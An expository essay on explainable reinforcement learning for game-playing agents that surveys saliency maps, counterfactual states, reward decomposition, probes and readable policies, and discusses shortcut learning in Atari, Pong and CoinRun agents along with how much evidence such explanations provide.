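# Why explaining the decisions of trained game-playing agents matters for debugging, strategy discovery and public trust

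## Game-playing agents and the kinds of explanation given for them

Explainable reinforcement learning is the area of AI research that tries to explain why a program trained on reward acts as it does. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes a game and chooses actions, and the training procedure makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. These agents have learned to play Atari games, chess, Go and strategy games, often at a level that people cannot match. Training produces a neural network and a score that measures how well the agent plays. The reasons for any particular move are in the network, but in a form that people cannot read directly.

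### One agent, one game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick the ball knocks out. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained a Breakout agent simple enough to follow from end to end. At each step, preprocessing turns the current screen grey, then shrinks and crops it to 80 by 80 pixels. Four layers of filters pick out visual patterns and pass them to a memory layer of 256 units, which carries over information from earlier frames because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The last layer outputs one number for each action the game allows, plus one extra number.

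The numbers for the actions are scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that govern which action the agent takes. The rule that leads from screen to action is the agent's policy. The extra number is the value estimate, a prediction of the total reward still to come from this position, with later rewards counting for less. Greydanus and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Over 40 million frames of training, the algorithm compared the reward received with the reward predicted by the value estimate. It made the actions just taken more likely when play went better than predicted and less likely when play went worse.

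Calculated from its layers, this network has about 1.1 million adjustable numbers, none of them labelled "ball" or "paddle". When the agent moves the paddle left, it may be because the ball is coming down on that side, because a shot from the left would reach a gap in the bricks, or because something on the display happened to coincide with moving left during training. The agent could score highly in any of these cases. Here, an explanation means any picture, text, example or model offered to establish which reason is correct.

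### Who asks for an explanation, and what would satisfy them

Researchers claim that explaining a game-playing agent's decisions has three benefits, each for a different group. Developers hope to find faults, such as reliance on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the designer meant the agent to use. Players hope to learn strategies from an agent that is better at the game than they are. Non-specialists, who will neither repair the agent nor play against it, need to judge whether to trust it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, instead list developers, end users and regulators, and add that each group has its own standard for a good explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue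 that an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent will not help end users calibrate their trust.

If an explanation of a game-playing agent's decisions is useful for debugging, strategy discovery or public trust, that does not prove it is useful for the other two. Papers in the field often don't mention this.

For a developer, the natural test of an explanation is whether it helps repair the agent, and Rachum and colleagues propose to measure this. They would give a broken agent and one explanation method to a coding agent (a language model that reads, runs and rewrites software), let it try to fix the fault, and then score the repaired agent at its task. One candidate fault, in a small grid world with treasures, is a discount factor of 0.3 per step instead of the correct 0.99. At 0.99, a treasure ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value. At 0.3 it keeps about six millionths,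 so the agent goes for whatever small treasure is nearby. The plan includes a control run in which the coding agent gets no explanation, since it might find the fault anyway. As of August 2026, this was still a proposed design with hypotheses but no results.

An explanation meant to teach a player should improve their play even when they no longer have a program's help. Gyevnar and Towers cite work by Puri and colleagues, who measured how well people solved chess puzzles with explanatory help from a program. This comes close to measuring learning, but the people had the help during the test.

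Trust needs more careful evaluation, because more trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. If people rate their trust in a sound agent and a faulty one at 60 out of 100, then rate both at 80 after seeing explanations, the explanations have raised trust without calibrating it. A test therefore has to include agents or situations that deserve distrust.

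### A saliency map, step by step

The best-known kind of explanation for Atari agents is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. Greydanus and colleagues make theirs by altering small parts of the screen one at a time and measuring how much the output changes.

Take the current frame, $I_t$, and pick a point on it with coordinates $(i, j)$. Make a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I_t)$, using a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels. Then mix the sharp frame with the blurred one according to a mask $M(i,j)$, which is strongest at the chosen point and fades out with a standard deviation of 5 pixels:

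$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result is an ordinary frame with one smudge on it. A grey square would also hide that part of the picture, but the network might respond to the square's edges and colour. The smudge mostly removes information, so if it lands on the ball, the ball's position becomes less certain.

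Next, run the network again with the smudged frame in place of the current one and all earlier frames left as they were. Write $\pi_u$ for the list of action scores before the softmax, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the sequence of frames that ends in the smudged one. The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the scores:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

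Greydanus and colleagues then moved the smudge and repeated the process at every fifth pixel in each direction. For an 80-by-80 frame, this took 256 extra runs of the network instead of the 6,400 needed to cover every pixel. They enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen and laid it over the game as a blue glow.

Suppose an agent has three actions, left, right and stay, with scores (2.0, 0.5, 0.1), and blurring the ball changes the scores to (0.8, 0.9, 0.1). The differences are 1.2, −0.4 and 0, so the ball's saliency, which is half the sum of their squares, is (1.44 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.80. Suppose the agent's input also includes the points display at the top of the screen, and blurring it gives (1.9, 0.5, 0.1). Only one score changes, by 0.1, so the display's saliency is 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. The ball is therefore 160 times as bright as the display on the saliency map. Blurring the ball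 also lowers the probability of going left from about 73 per cent to 38 per cent and makes right the most likely action.

The formula does not always reflect behaviour so closely. Suppose a smudge raises all three scores by 1.0. The saliency is then 1.5, nearly twice that of the ball. Yet the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities and the agent's behaviour do not change. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores for legibility, because maps made from the probabilities were less sharp.

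A separate red map shows half the squared change in the value estimate. It can highlight quite different places from the map for action scores. For example, a half-dug tunnel through the bricks may matter a great deal for how many points are still to come but hardly at all for the next movement of the paddle. The brightness of the two maps is not comparable, since one measures changes in action scores and the other measures changes in predicted reward.

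Researchers can also make heat maps from gradients or attention weights. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This takes little computation, but the change that most affects the output may not resemble anything that could appear in the game. Some networks contain an attention module, a component that gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others, and researchers display those weights. All of these maps mark locations, so a bright patch on the ball does not show whether the ball's height or its distance from the paddle mattered. Only separate tests can establish whether such patches mark the true causes of a move.

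### Other kinds of explanation

A counterfactual state is an altered game position in which the agent would have chosen a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, give an example from Space Invaders, where the player's ship fires at rows of descending enemies. In the real position the agent moves left and shoots, but if one enemy is removed, it moves right. Their method trains a second network to redraw the screen with as small a change as possible. It is intended for an end user who pauses a replay and asks for such a picture before accepting the agent for use. The redrawn screen has to show a position that could occur in the game, which is difficult to achieve. For example, one generated Ms. Pac-Man screen in the literature is missing Ms. Pac-Man. According to *Explaining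 Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari.

Strategy summaries describe an agent's general behaviour through a short set of clips or positions. An algorithm such as HIGHLIGHTS selects these from many hours of play, picking moments where the choice of action made a large difference. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, warn that this selection can mislead because the important moments tend to be the same for every agent in a game, such as reaching the goal or escaping a danger, so agents of very different ability may look alike in their summaries. A newer variant replaces the clips with prose. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, turned 50 episodes of an agent's play in a small grid world into written captions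 and had a language model condense them into a description of the agent's habits. Viewers then don't have to find the patterns themselves, but the language model may report patterns that are not there.

Reward decomposition splits the agent's predicted reward into named parts. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used four parts for Pac-Man: ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts eaten and dying. The network learns a separate prediction for each part and each action, and the agent picks the action with the largest sum. Suppose the predictions for going left are 6 from pills and −1 from dying, a total of 5, while those for going right are 2 from pills, 9 from ghosts and −8 from dying, a total of 3. The agent goes left, and a bar chart of the parts shows that the ghosts on the right were worth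 more than anything on the left, but the predicted penalty for dying cancelled most of their value. Because the agent chooses by adding up these same numbers, the explanation is directly tied to the choice, unlike a heat map computed after training. However, someone has to name the parts before training begins.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a human concept from the network's internal activity. For Breakout, researchers could record the 256 numbers in the memory layer at thousands of moments, note each time whether the ball was travelling left or right, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts the direction. If the sum is right 95 per cent of the time in games not used for the fitting, where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, the network carries that information, but it may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have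 to change the activity and see whether the agent's moves change too.

Finally, researchers can replace the opaque network with a readable model, such as a decision tree, or train a readable model to imitate it. A decision tree for Breakout might begin by checking whether the ball is to the left of the paddle and, if so, move left. When the tree is itself the agent, reading it gives the true reason for each move. The reasons given by a tree that only imitates a neural network apply to the network only as far as the two agree. Admoni and colleagues note that simplified models of this sort usually involve a trade-off between accuracy and ease of reading. For example, a tree that copies a strong agent closely may grow too large for anyone to follow.

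### How the field sorts them

No standard classification of explanations exists. Septon and colleagues use a common one, which separates local explanations (of one decision) from global ones (of the agent's general behaviour). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what each method explains and how. It lists three things a method may explain: the whole policy (176 works), a single action (90), or a particular sequence of play (13).

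The kinds described above fall into this scheme as follows.

| Kind of explanation | What it explains | Works that Saulières counts |
|---|---|---|
| Readable policies (trees, rules, equations, programs and the like) | Whole policy | 88, of which 34 imitate an existing agent |
| Policy summaries | Whole policy | 29, of which 13 show sequences of play |
| Saliency maps | Single action | 32 |
| Explanations by predicted reward | Single action | 10, of which 8 use reward decomposition |
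| Counterfactual states | Single action | 5 |

The counts need some caution because some works appear under more than one heading, probes have no category of their own, and much of the "readable" group comes from researchers who wanted faster learning and got readability as a by-product. The small number for sequences is the most important count, since strategy in a game is mostly found in sequences of actions. Digging a tunnel in Breakout, for example, is a sub-strategy, a recognisable routine within the agent's play. It takes many paddle movements, and a heat map of one frame can show only a moment of it at best. Saulières suspects that the gap exists because the field inherited methods for explaining image classifiers, which deal with one decision or the whole model because a classifier has no sequence of play.

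### What counts as evidence

Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 tested their explanations on people. The claimed benefits for debugging, strategy discovery and public trust also rest on other kinds of evidence, which vary greatly in strength.

Much of the writing on explaining these agents argues that they are opaque, that opaque systems are risky, and that explanations should therefore help. This argument is a reason to look for a benefit, but it doesn't show that one exists. Case reports go further by describing a fault or strategy that a researcher found by studying an agent with some tool. One good case proves that such a find is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the tool would succeed, because researchers publish striking finds rather than failed attempts.

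An intervention is a deliberate change to the game or the network, made to test a claim about causes. If a map suggests that the agent relies on the ball, a researcher can test this by moving the ball and leaving everything else unchanged. Interventions are the strongest check on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produces the agent's decision. They don't show whether anyone understood the explanation or did anything useful with it.

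Testing whether an explanation helps people understand an agent requires experiments with people, and the result depends heavily on the question asked. Rachum and colleagues observe that each way of testing implies a view of what understanding is. Using satisfaction ratings implies that people understand if enough of them feel that they do. Using prediction tests implies that understanding means guessing the agent's output, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that the next action may be easy to guess anyway and that, in a game of thousands of actions, a correct guess reveals little about the larger plan. Experimenters can also plant a fault in an agent, so that they know the right answer, and count how many participants find it with and without an explanation.

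Two further sources of evidence come from outside the laboratory. Records of professional play show whether human experts' moves improved after strong agents appeared, over many years and with real stakes. But players gained access to the agents' moves, the agents' evaluations of positions and each other's analysis at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these caused any improvement. Opinion surveys record what the public says about trusting AI systems and wanting explanations from them, but people may act differently when faced with a working agent.

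## Why watching an agent play may not be enough

A developer who suspects that an agent relies on a shortcut may not be able to confirm it by watching the agent play, however many games she watches. The theoretical case for explanations starts from this limitation. Suppose that two policies choose the same action in every position that comes up in ordinary play. From the same opening position, they make the same first move, reach the same second position, and continue identically to the end of the game. If chance plays a part, any given game is equally likely under both policies. Their scores match too, and any difference between them lies in positions that ordinary play never reaches.

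In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort a game's positions by whether and how an agent could reach them. On-policy positions come up in the agent's normal play, while off-policy positions would come up if it played differently. Unreachable positions make sense within the game, but no sequence of moves from the start leads to them. An ordinary score measures only on-policy play, which Witty and colleagues regard as the weakest test of what an agent has learned.

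### Two cues that always agree

In an invented game, an agent stands in a corridor with a coin at one end, left or right at random, and scores a point for walking to the coin. A lamp hangs at each end, and throughout training only the lamp above the coin is lit. The agent could learn to walk to the coin, to walk to the lit lamp, or to walk to both when they are together and go left when they are at opposite ends.

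| Coin | Lit lamp | Occurs in training | Coin-follower goes | Lamp-follower goes | Left-if-they-disagree goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Left | Right | No | Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Left | No | Right | Left | Left |

All three policies score 100 per cent in training. When the lamps light at random, the coin-follower still scores 100 per cent, the lamp-follower drops to 50, and the third policy gets 75. If the lit lamp is always at the wrong end, the lamp-follower never scores, though it walks down the corridor as competently as before.

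Extra cues make the problem much worse. If five cues each take two values and always agree in training, the agent sees only two of the 32 possible combinations. Training doesn't determine what it does in the other 30, so if it chooses between two actions, 2³⁰ policies, about a billion, fit the training perfectly.

Nothing in the reward favors one of these policies over another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on new examples of the kind used in training. They studied image, language and medical models, which don't play games, and found that models differing only in such things as the random seed could behave very differently under stress tests. They distinguish this from the case where the misleading cue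 carries real information that the proper cue lacks, so ignoring it lowers the training score. In the corridor, an agent can ignore the misleading cue without lowering its score, because the coin alone is enough.

Game-playing agents show the same thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem about 89 per cent of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) followed this up with smaller mazes, which took little enough computation that they could train over a thousand agents. In one experiment they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line and varied only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes.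 Given a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most still navigated competently.

The likely reason is that screens encode yellow as high red and green values. An agent can find a yellow line through either value, and which one it ends up using is a matter of luck. Colour encoding doesn't explain everything, though. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. So a finding about one trained agent, whether from tests or an explanation, may not hold for another agent trained the same way.

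### Testing without looking inside

None of this is yet a reason to look inside the network. If the coin is at one end and the lit lamp at the other, a single game shows whether an agent follows the coin or the lamp. Any difference between two agents that affects play must show up in some position, and a tester can see it by putting both agents in that position. In principle, then, behavioural testing can find every fault that affects play, and an explanation can't reveal any more of them.

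In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that altering the game is the only way to demonstrate a shortcut explicitly. They built more than 224 altered versions of 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one altered version the cars stand still.

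Most of the alterations make the game easier, because if an agent's score falls on a harder game, the added difficulty may explain the drop. Blüml and colleagues therefore had about 130 people each learn one of 15 games, play it, and then play an altered version. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. Every type of deep agent did badly on most of the altered versions, and even the least affected type lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

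This rules out the explanation that the game got harder, but it doesn't establish that a shortcut caused the failure. An image unlike any in training might also disrupt a network that had relied on the right features. In Amidar, the player scores by walking each stretch of a grid for the first time while dodging enemies. When Witty and colleagues filled in one stretch beforehand, which if anything left the player less to do, their agent mostly stood still and its reward fell to about a tenth. An agent trained on such boards reached 77 per cent of the normal score, so the boards were playable. The test exposed a fault, but it's hard to say what cue, if any, the agent was missing.

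Careful test design can narrow down the possible explanations for an agent's behaviour. If only one thing changes at a time, a drop in score has only one possible trigger. A test can also distinguish between two explanations of the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues asked whether their agent in the platform game CoinRun was heading for the end wall or just heading right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there.

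Passing a test can also be misleading. If a test puts the coin on the left and the lit lamp on the right, a policy that goes left whenever the two are on different sides will reach the coin by accident. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that machine learning models in general may be unreliable even if they do well outside their training conditions, because a good result can be luck when training allows more than one solution.

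### Which alteration to try first

Behavioural testing is difficult because there are so many possible tests. Suppose a tester could change twenty features of the screen. Changing them one at a time takes twenty tests, but some faults appear only when two features change together. There are 190 pairs, and about a million combinations of all sizes. An agent that follows the majority of three cues (the coin, the lamp and the floor colour) still finds the coin when only the lamp or only the floor is misleading, but fails when both are. A tester who moves only the coin makes both the lamp and the floor misleading, so she discovers the fault, but she still has to find out which cues caused it. In a real game, most features take many values, testers must repeat each test to average out luck, and they must test every retrained agent again.

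An explanation may help by showing which tests to run first. Suppose exactly one of the 210 single and paired changes reveals the fault. Trying them in random order takes 105.5 tests on average. If an explanation yields a shortlist of ten that includes the revealing change 90 per cent of the time, trying the shortlist first lowers the average to 16. The average is 58 if the shortlist includes that change only half the time, and it stays at 105.5 if the shortlist is no better than ten changes picked at random.

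On this view, an explanation is useful when it leads someone to a revealing test sooner. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue for using saliency maps this way. They recommend turning a map into a claim about which things on the screen are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then test the claim by changing the game. Atrey and colleagues didn't measure how many tests a map saves, though, and the argument depends on that number.

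Testers can also look for possible shortcuts without an explanation, by calculating from recorded games which features move together. In Pong, agents learned to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the heights of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99 per cent, which anyone could have calculated beforehand. But a list of correlated features shows only where a shortcut is possible. An explanation, if it is faithful, might narrow the list to the features that a particular agent uses.

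### How far a saliency map should change a belief

Suppose that 20 per cent of agents of some type rely on a particular shortcut. A saliency map highlights the suspect cue in 90 per cent of the agents that rely on it and in 30 per cent of sound ones. (All these numbers are invented.) A researcher makes a map of a new agent, and the cue lights up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent relies on the shortcut is now

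$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{highlighted}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

Suppose that 200 of a thousand agents have the shortcut and the other 800 are sound. The map highlights the cue in 180 of the agents with the shortcut and in 240 of the sound ones. So most of the agents in which it highlights the cue are sound, even though it detects 90% of the shortcuts.

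Next the researcher moves the cue and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose this changes the play of 95 per cent of shortcut agents and 5 per cent of sound ones, and count any change as a positive result. Among the highlighted agents, 171 of the 180 shortcut agents and 12 of the 240 sound ones test positive, so an agent that tests positive has a 171 in 183, or 93 per cent, chance of using a shortcut. Without the map, the same result would have raised the chance from 20 per cent to 83. The map therefore adds only about ten points to the evidence from the intervention, though it is more useful if it led the researcher to test that cue.

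With these numbers, a map that doesn't highlight the cue is more informative, since it lowers the chance of a shortcut from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. That depends on the strong assumption that maps rarely miss a shortcut.

This result depends mostly on the ratio of 90 to 30. If sound agents' maps also highlighted the cue 90 per cent of the time, the map would leave the chance at 20 per cent. This could easily happen, because a sound Pong agent also has reasons to respond to the opponent's paddle. Atrey and colleagues also found that altering the score display in Amidar in several ways reduced the agent's performance by different amounts. The saliency of the display hardly changed, so its brightness on the map was a poor guide to how the agent depended on it.

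The conclusion also depends on how common the shortcut is. If only 2 per cent of agents have it, a positive result from the map raises the chance that this agent does to 6 per cent, and a positive result from the intervention then raises it to 54 per cent, which is only slightly above even.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Some sound networks may react badly to any disturbance in one part of the screen, which would both brighten the map and worsen play when the cue moves. If 30 per cent of the highlighted sound agents tested positive instead of 5 per cent, the final figure would be 70 per cent.

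Finally, the researcher has to choose the cue before looking. If she scans twenty cues for a bright one, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of lighting up in a sound agent, she will find at least one in 99.9 per cent of sound agents. She can then easily come up with an explanation of why the agent uses that cue, but it is worth very little until someone tests it.

### What would count as understanding the agent

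Suppose a viewer watches the lamp-following agent play its normal game and believes that it follows the coin. Researchers use four main kinds of test to check whether someone understands an agent, and this viewer would pass most of them despite being wrong.

A person who has watched an agent play may rate her own understanding of it highly. Such ratings can show that an explanation is confusing or tiresome, but they don't measure whether her belief about the agent is true.

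Another way to test an explanation is to check whether a simpler model makes the same moves as the agent. "Walk towards the coin" and "walk towards the lit lamp" both match the agent in every training position, so a perfect match on ordinary play still doesn't show which rule the agent follows, which is what the explanation was supposed to settle. Comparing the models in altered games would require someone to choose the alterations. A match also doesn't show whether a person can follow the model.

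She also predicts the agent's every move correctly until a game comes up in which the cues disagree. Prediction is a good test of understanding only if the test includes such games. People can also predict well by learning an agent's habits without knowing what produces them.

A repair test is harder to pass with a false belief. If the agent starts failing because the lamps have changed, a developer who thinks it follows the coin will probably look in the wrong place. But she could fix it without learning anything, by randomising everything on the screen except the coin and training again. Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark that scores explanations by repair, and they accept that a method might raise the score without improving anyone's understanding. Someone can also know exactly what is wrong but lack the engineering skill to fix it. And a chess player studying a sound agent has nothing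 to repair, so a repair test can't measure whether she has understood its strategy.

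## Faults that researchers found by looking inside agents

The most direct evidence that explanations help with debugging is the faults that researchers have found by using them. In a complete case, a researcher notices something odd, obtains an explanation, uses it to diagnose the fault, tests the diagnosis and repairs the agent. Most published cases do not get as far as the repair.

### Two Atari agents and their heat maps

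Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. Their saliency maps, made by blurring small patches of the screen, suggested otherwise. As the ball approached and the agent lined up the shot, almost nothing was bright except the agent's own paddle, and even the ball was dark. After the agent hit the ball, only the ball was bright.

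Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. The opponent follows fixed rules, so a precise series of paddle movements wins the point almost every time, and an agent that has learned the series hardly needs to track the ball. If so, the agent is overfitted to one opponent and may do badly against another. The researchers argue that nobody could have learned this from the agent's behaviour alone.

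However, the maps fit a less worrying explanation equally well. The blur affects only the current frame, and this agent has a memory, so if it saw the ball a few frames ago, it can easily extrapolate the ball's path without seeing it now. An agent that tracked the ball this way, and could cope with a new opponent, would also have a dark ball on its map. In another experiment, the researchers shrank the contents of the memory layer by 1 per cent and found that the Pong agent's policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits the memory explanation, although they caution that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Testing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would help to settle the matter, but they report no such test. The maps don't rule out luring either, since a memorised series of movements could include it.

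In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agent never reached human scores. On the maps of several partly trained agents, the corridors were bright, but the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man were dark. Eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, so the agents may have been using the corridors to work out their own position. Because the ghosts were dark, Greydanus and colleagues checked how the game rewarded being caught and found that the agent received a reward of zero.

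Anyone can confirm that zero by logging the rewards, so this diagnosis is better supported than the one for Pong. It is less certain that the zero caused the failure. An agent that is caught also loses a life, and with it the chance to score points later, so it could in principle learn to avoid ghosts without any penalty. But at a discount factor of 0.99, a point 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of a point now, so an agent with lives to spare would have little to lose. The obvious way to test this, and to repair the agent, is to add a penalty for being caught and train again. Greydanus and colleagues don't report trying this.

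They also made maps of two other weak agents. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent should have been jumping to. In Enduro, a racing game, it highlighted the distant mountains instead of the car ahead. These maps show what is wrong with the agents' play, but no one found a cause from them.

### The shortcut in Pong

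Delfosse and colleagues report the most complete case. Their ordinary Pong agents scored well, so there was no symptom to investigate. Heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The researchers found the fault in a different agent, which they had designed to be readable.

This agent chooses a move in three steps. First, it lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, recent position and colour. In these experiments, the list came from the game's memory, so it was nearly free of errors. Next, the agent calculates relations from a set that people defined in advance, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one. Finally, a decision tree uses these numbers to pick an action. Neural networks are easier to train than trees, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small network to choose actions from the relations and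 then fitted a tree to imitate it. In Skiing, for example, one branch of the tree steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels past the left flag.

In Pong, the branch that the researchers followed compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they examined the opponent's movements, they found that it follows the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle also lines up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

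To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 100, the raw scores for the ordinary game convert to about 105 for the agent that plays from pixels and 107 for the readable agent. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play. The readable agent's tree would have been unaffected if it made no use of the opponent, so the fall confirms the diagnosis for that agent. The fall is weaker evidence about the pixel agent, because a screen with a missing paddle is unlike anything in its training. Delfosse and colleagues also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This is a fairer test of a pixel agent, and they cite both versions as reasons to doubt the heat maps.

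The maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but they also highlighted the ball, and they did not show that the agent needed the paddle but not the ball.

Repairing the readable agent was simple. In describing their method, Delfosse and colleagues suggest deleting one relation, the distance between the two paddles. In the experiment, they instead deleted the opponent from the list of objects, so that no relation could involve it, and trained the agent again. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, a difference well within the variation between runs. This score shows that an agent doesn't need to see this opponent to beat it. The new agent could also play against the hidden opponent, which was guaranteed because its input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible.

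This fault differs from the one Greydanus and colleagues suspected. The Pong game used here repeats the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, which would spoil any memorised series of movements.

Such repairs can go wrong, as happened in other games in the same study. In Boxing, the agent with trimmed inputs scored 69, while the one with full inputs scored 97. In Skiing, both the pixel agent and the readable agent with full inputs did worse than random play. The researchers added a reward for being close to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed as well.

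Readable agents also depend on which relations people give them. If people leave out the relation that a shortcut would use, the tree can't show the shortcut. Mazes such as the one in Ms. Pac-Man need information that the current set of relations doesn't contain, and Delfosse and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Reading and editing a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to play the game, then tried to interpret the network's internal workings directly. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so its value estimate is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level.

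Their method divides this estimate among the things on the screen. Let $a$ be the activity of one layer inside the network and $F(a)$ the value estimate that the later layers compute from it. Turn the activity up from zero to $a$ in small steps, and at each step measure how sensitive the value estimate is to each unit in the layer. Average the sensitivities and multiply by the unit's actual activity:

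$$\text{contribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate for this screen and the estimate when the layer's activations are all zero. If the two estimates are 0.90 and 0.80, for example, a coin might contribute +0.15 and a buzzsaw −0.05. A second calculation groups the layer's units into a few features, which people then label by looking at the screens that activate them most. One feature responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left.

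With this display, Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why the agent had failed a level. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted towards the buzzsaw, which reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers also searched for moments when play turned out much better or worse than the value estimate. At one such moment, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's moves.

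These are readings of hand-picked examples, so the researchers tested the features by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and lets everything else through. If the label is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what ended each failed attempt.

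| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed anything else. Removing the other feature mostly increased collisions with enemies moving left, but also with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it.

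The last row of the table shows that the explanation is incomplete. An agent that couldn't detect buzzsaws at all would hit one in about 32 per cent of levels, so the edit took the agent only about 39 per cent of the way to blindness. Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their display did not show. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50 per cent of the way before it started to damage the agent's other abilities.

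They also didn't repair any faults. Every edit made the agent worse, and they list improving an agent by editing it as an open question. Their diagnosis of the hidden buzzsaw suggests giving the agent a memory, but they didn't test whether this would prevent such failures.

Their results also suggest that the method works worst on the agents that most need debugging. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. The networks trained on 100 levels completed only about 63 per cent of new levels, and the researchers judged that between 4 and 53 per cent of their features made sense. The networks trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99 per cent of new levels, and the share of features that made sense rose to between 70 and 96 per cent. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes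 guess which network they were rating. But if the pattern holds, an agent that has memorised its training levels is more likely to fail and harder to interpret.

### A coin that looked like the goal

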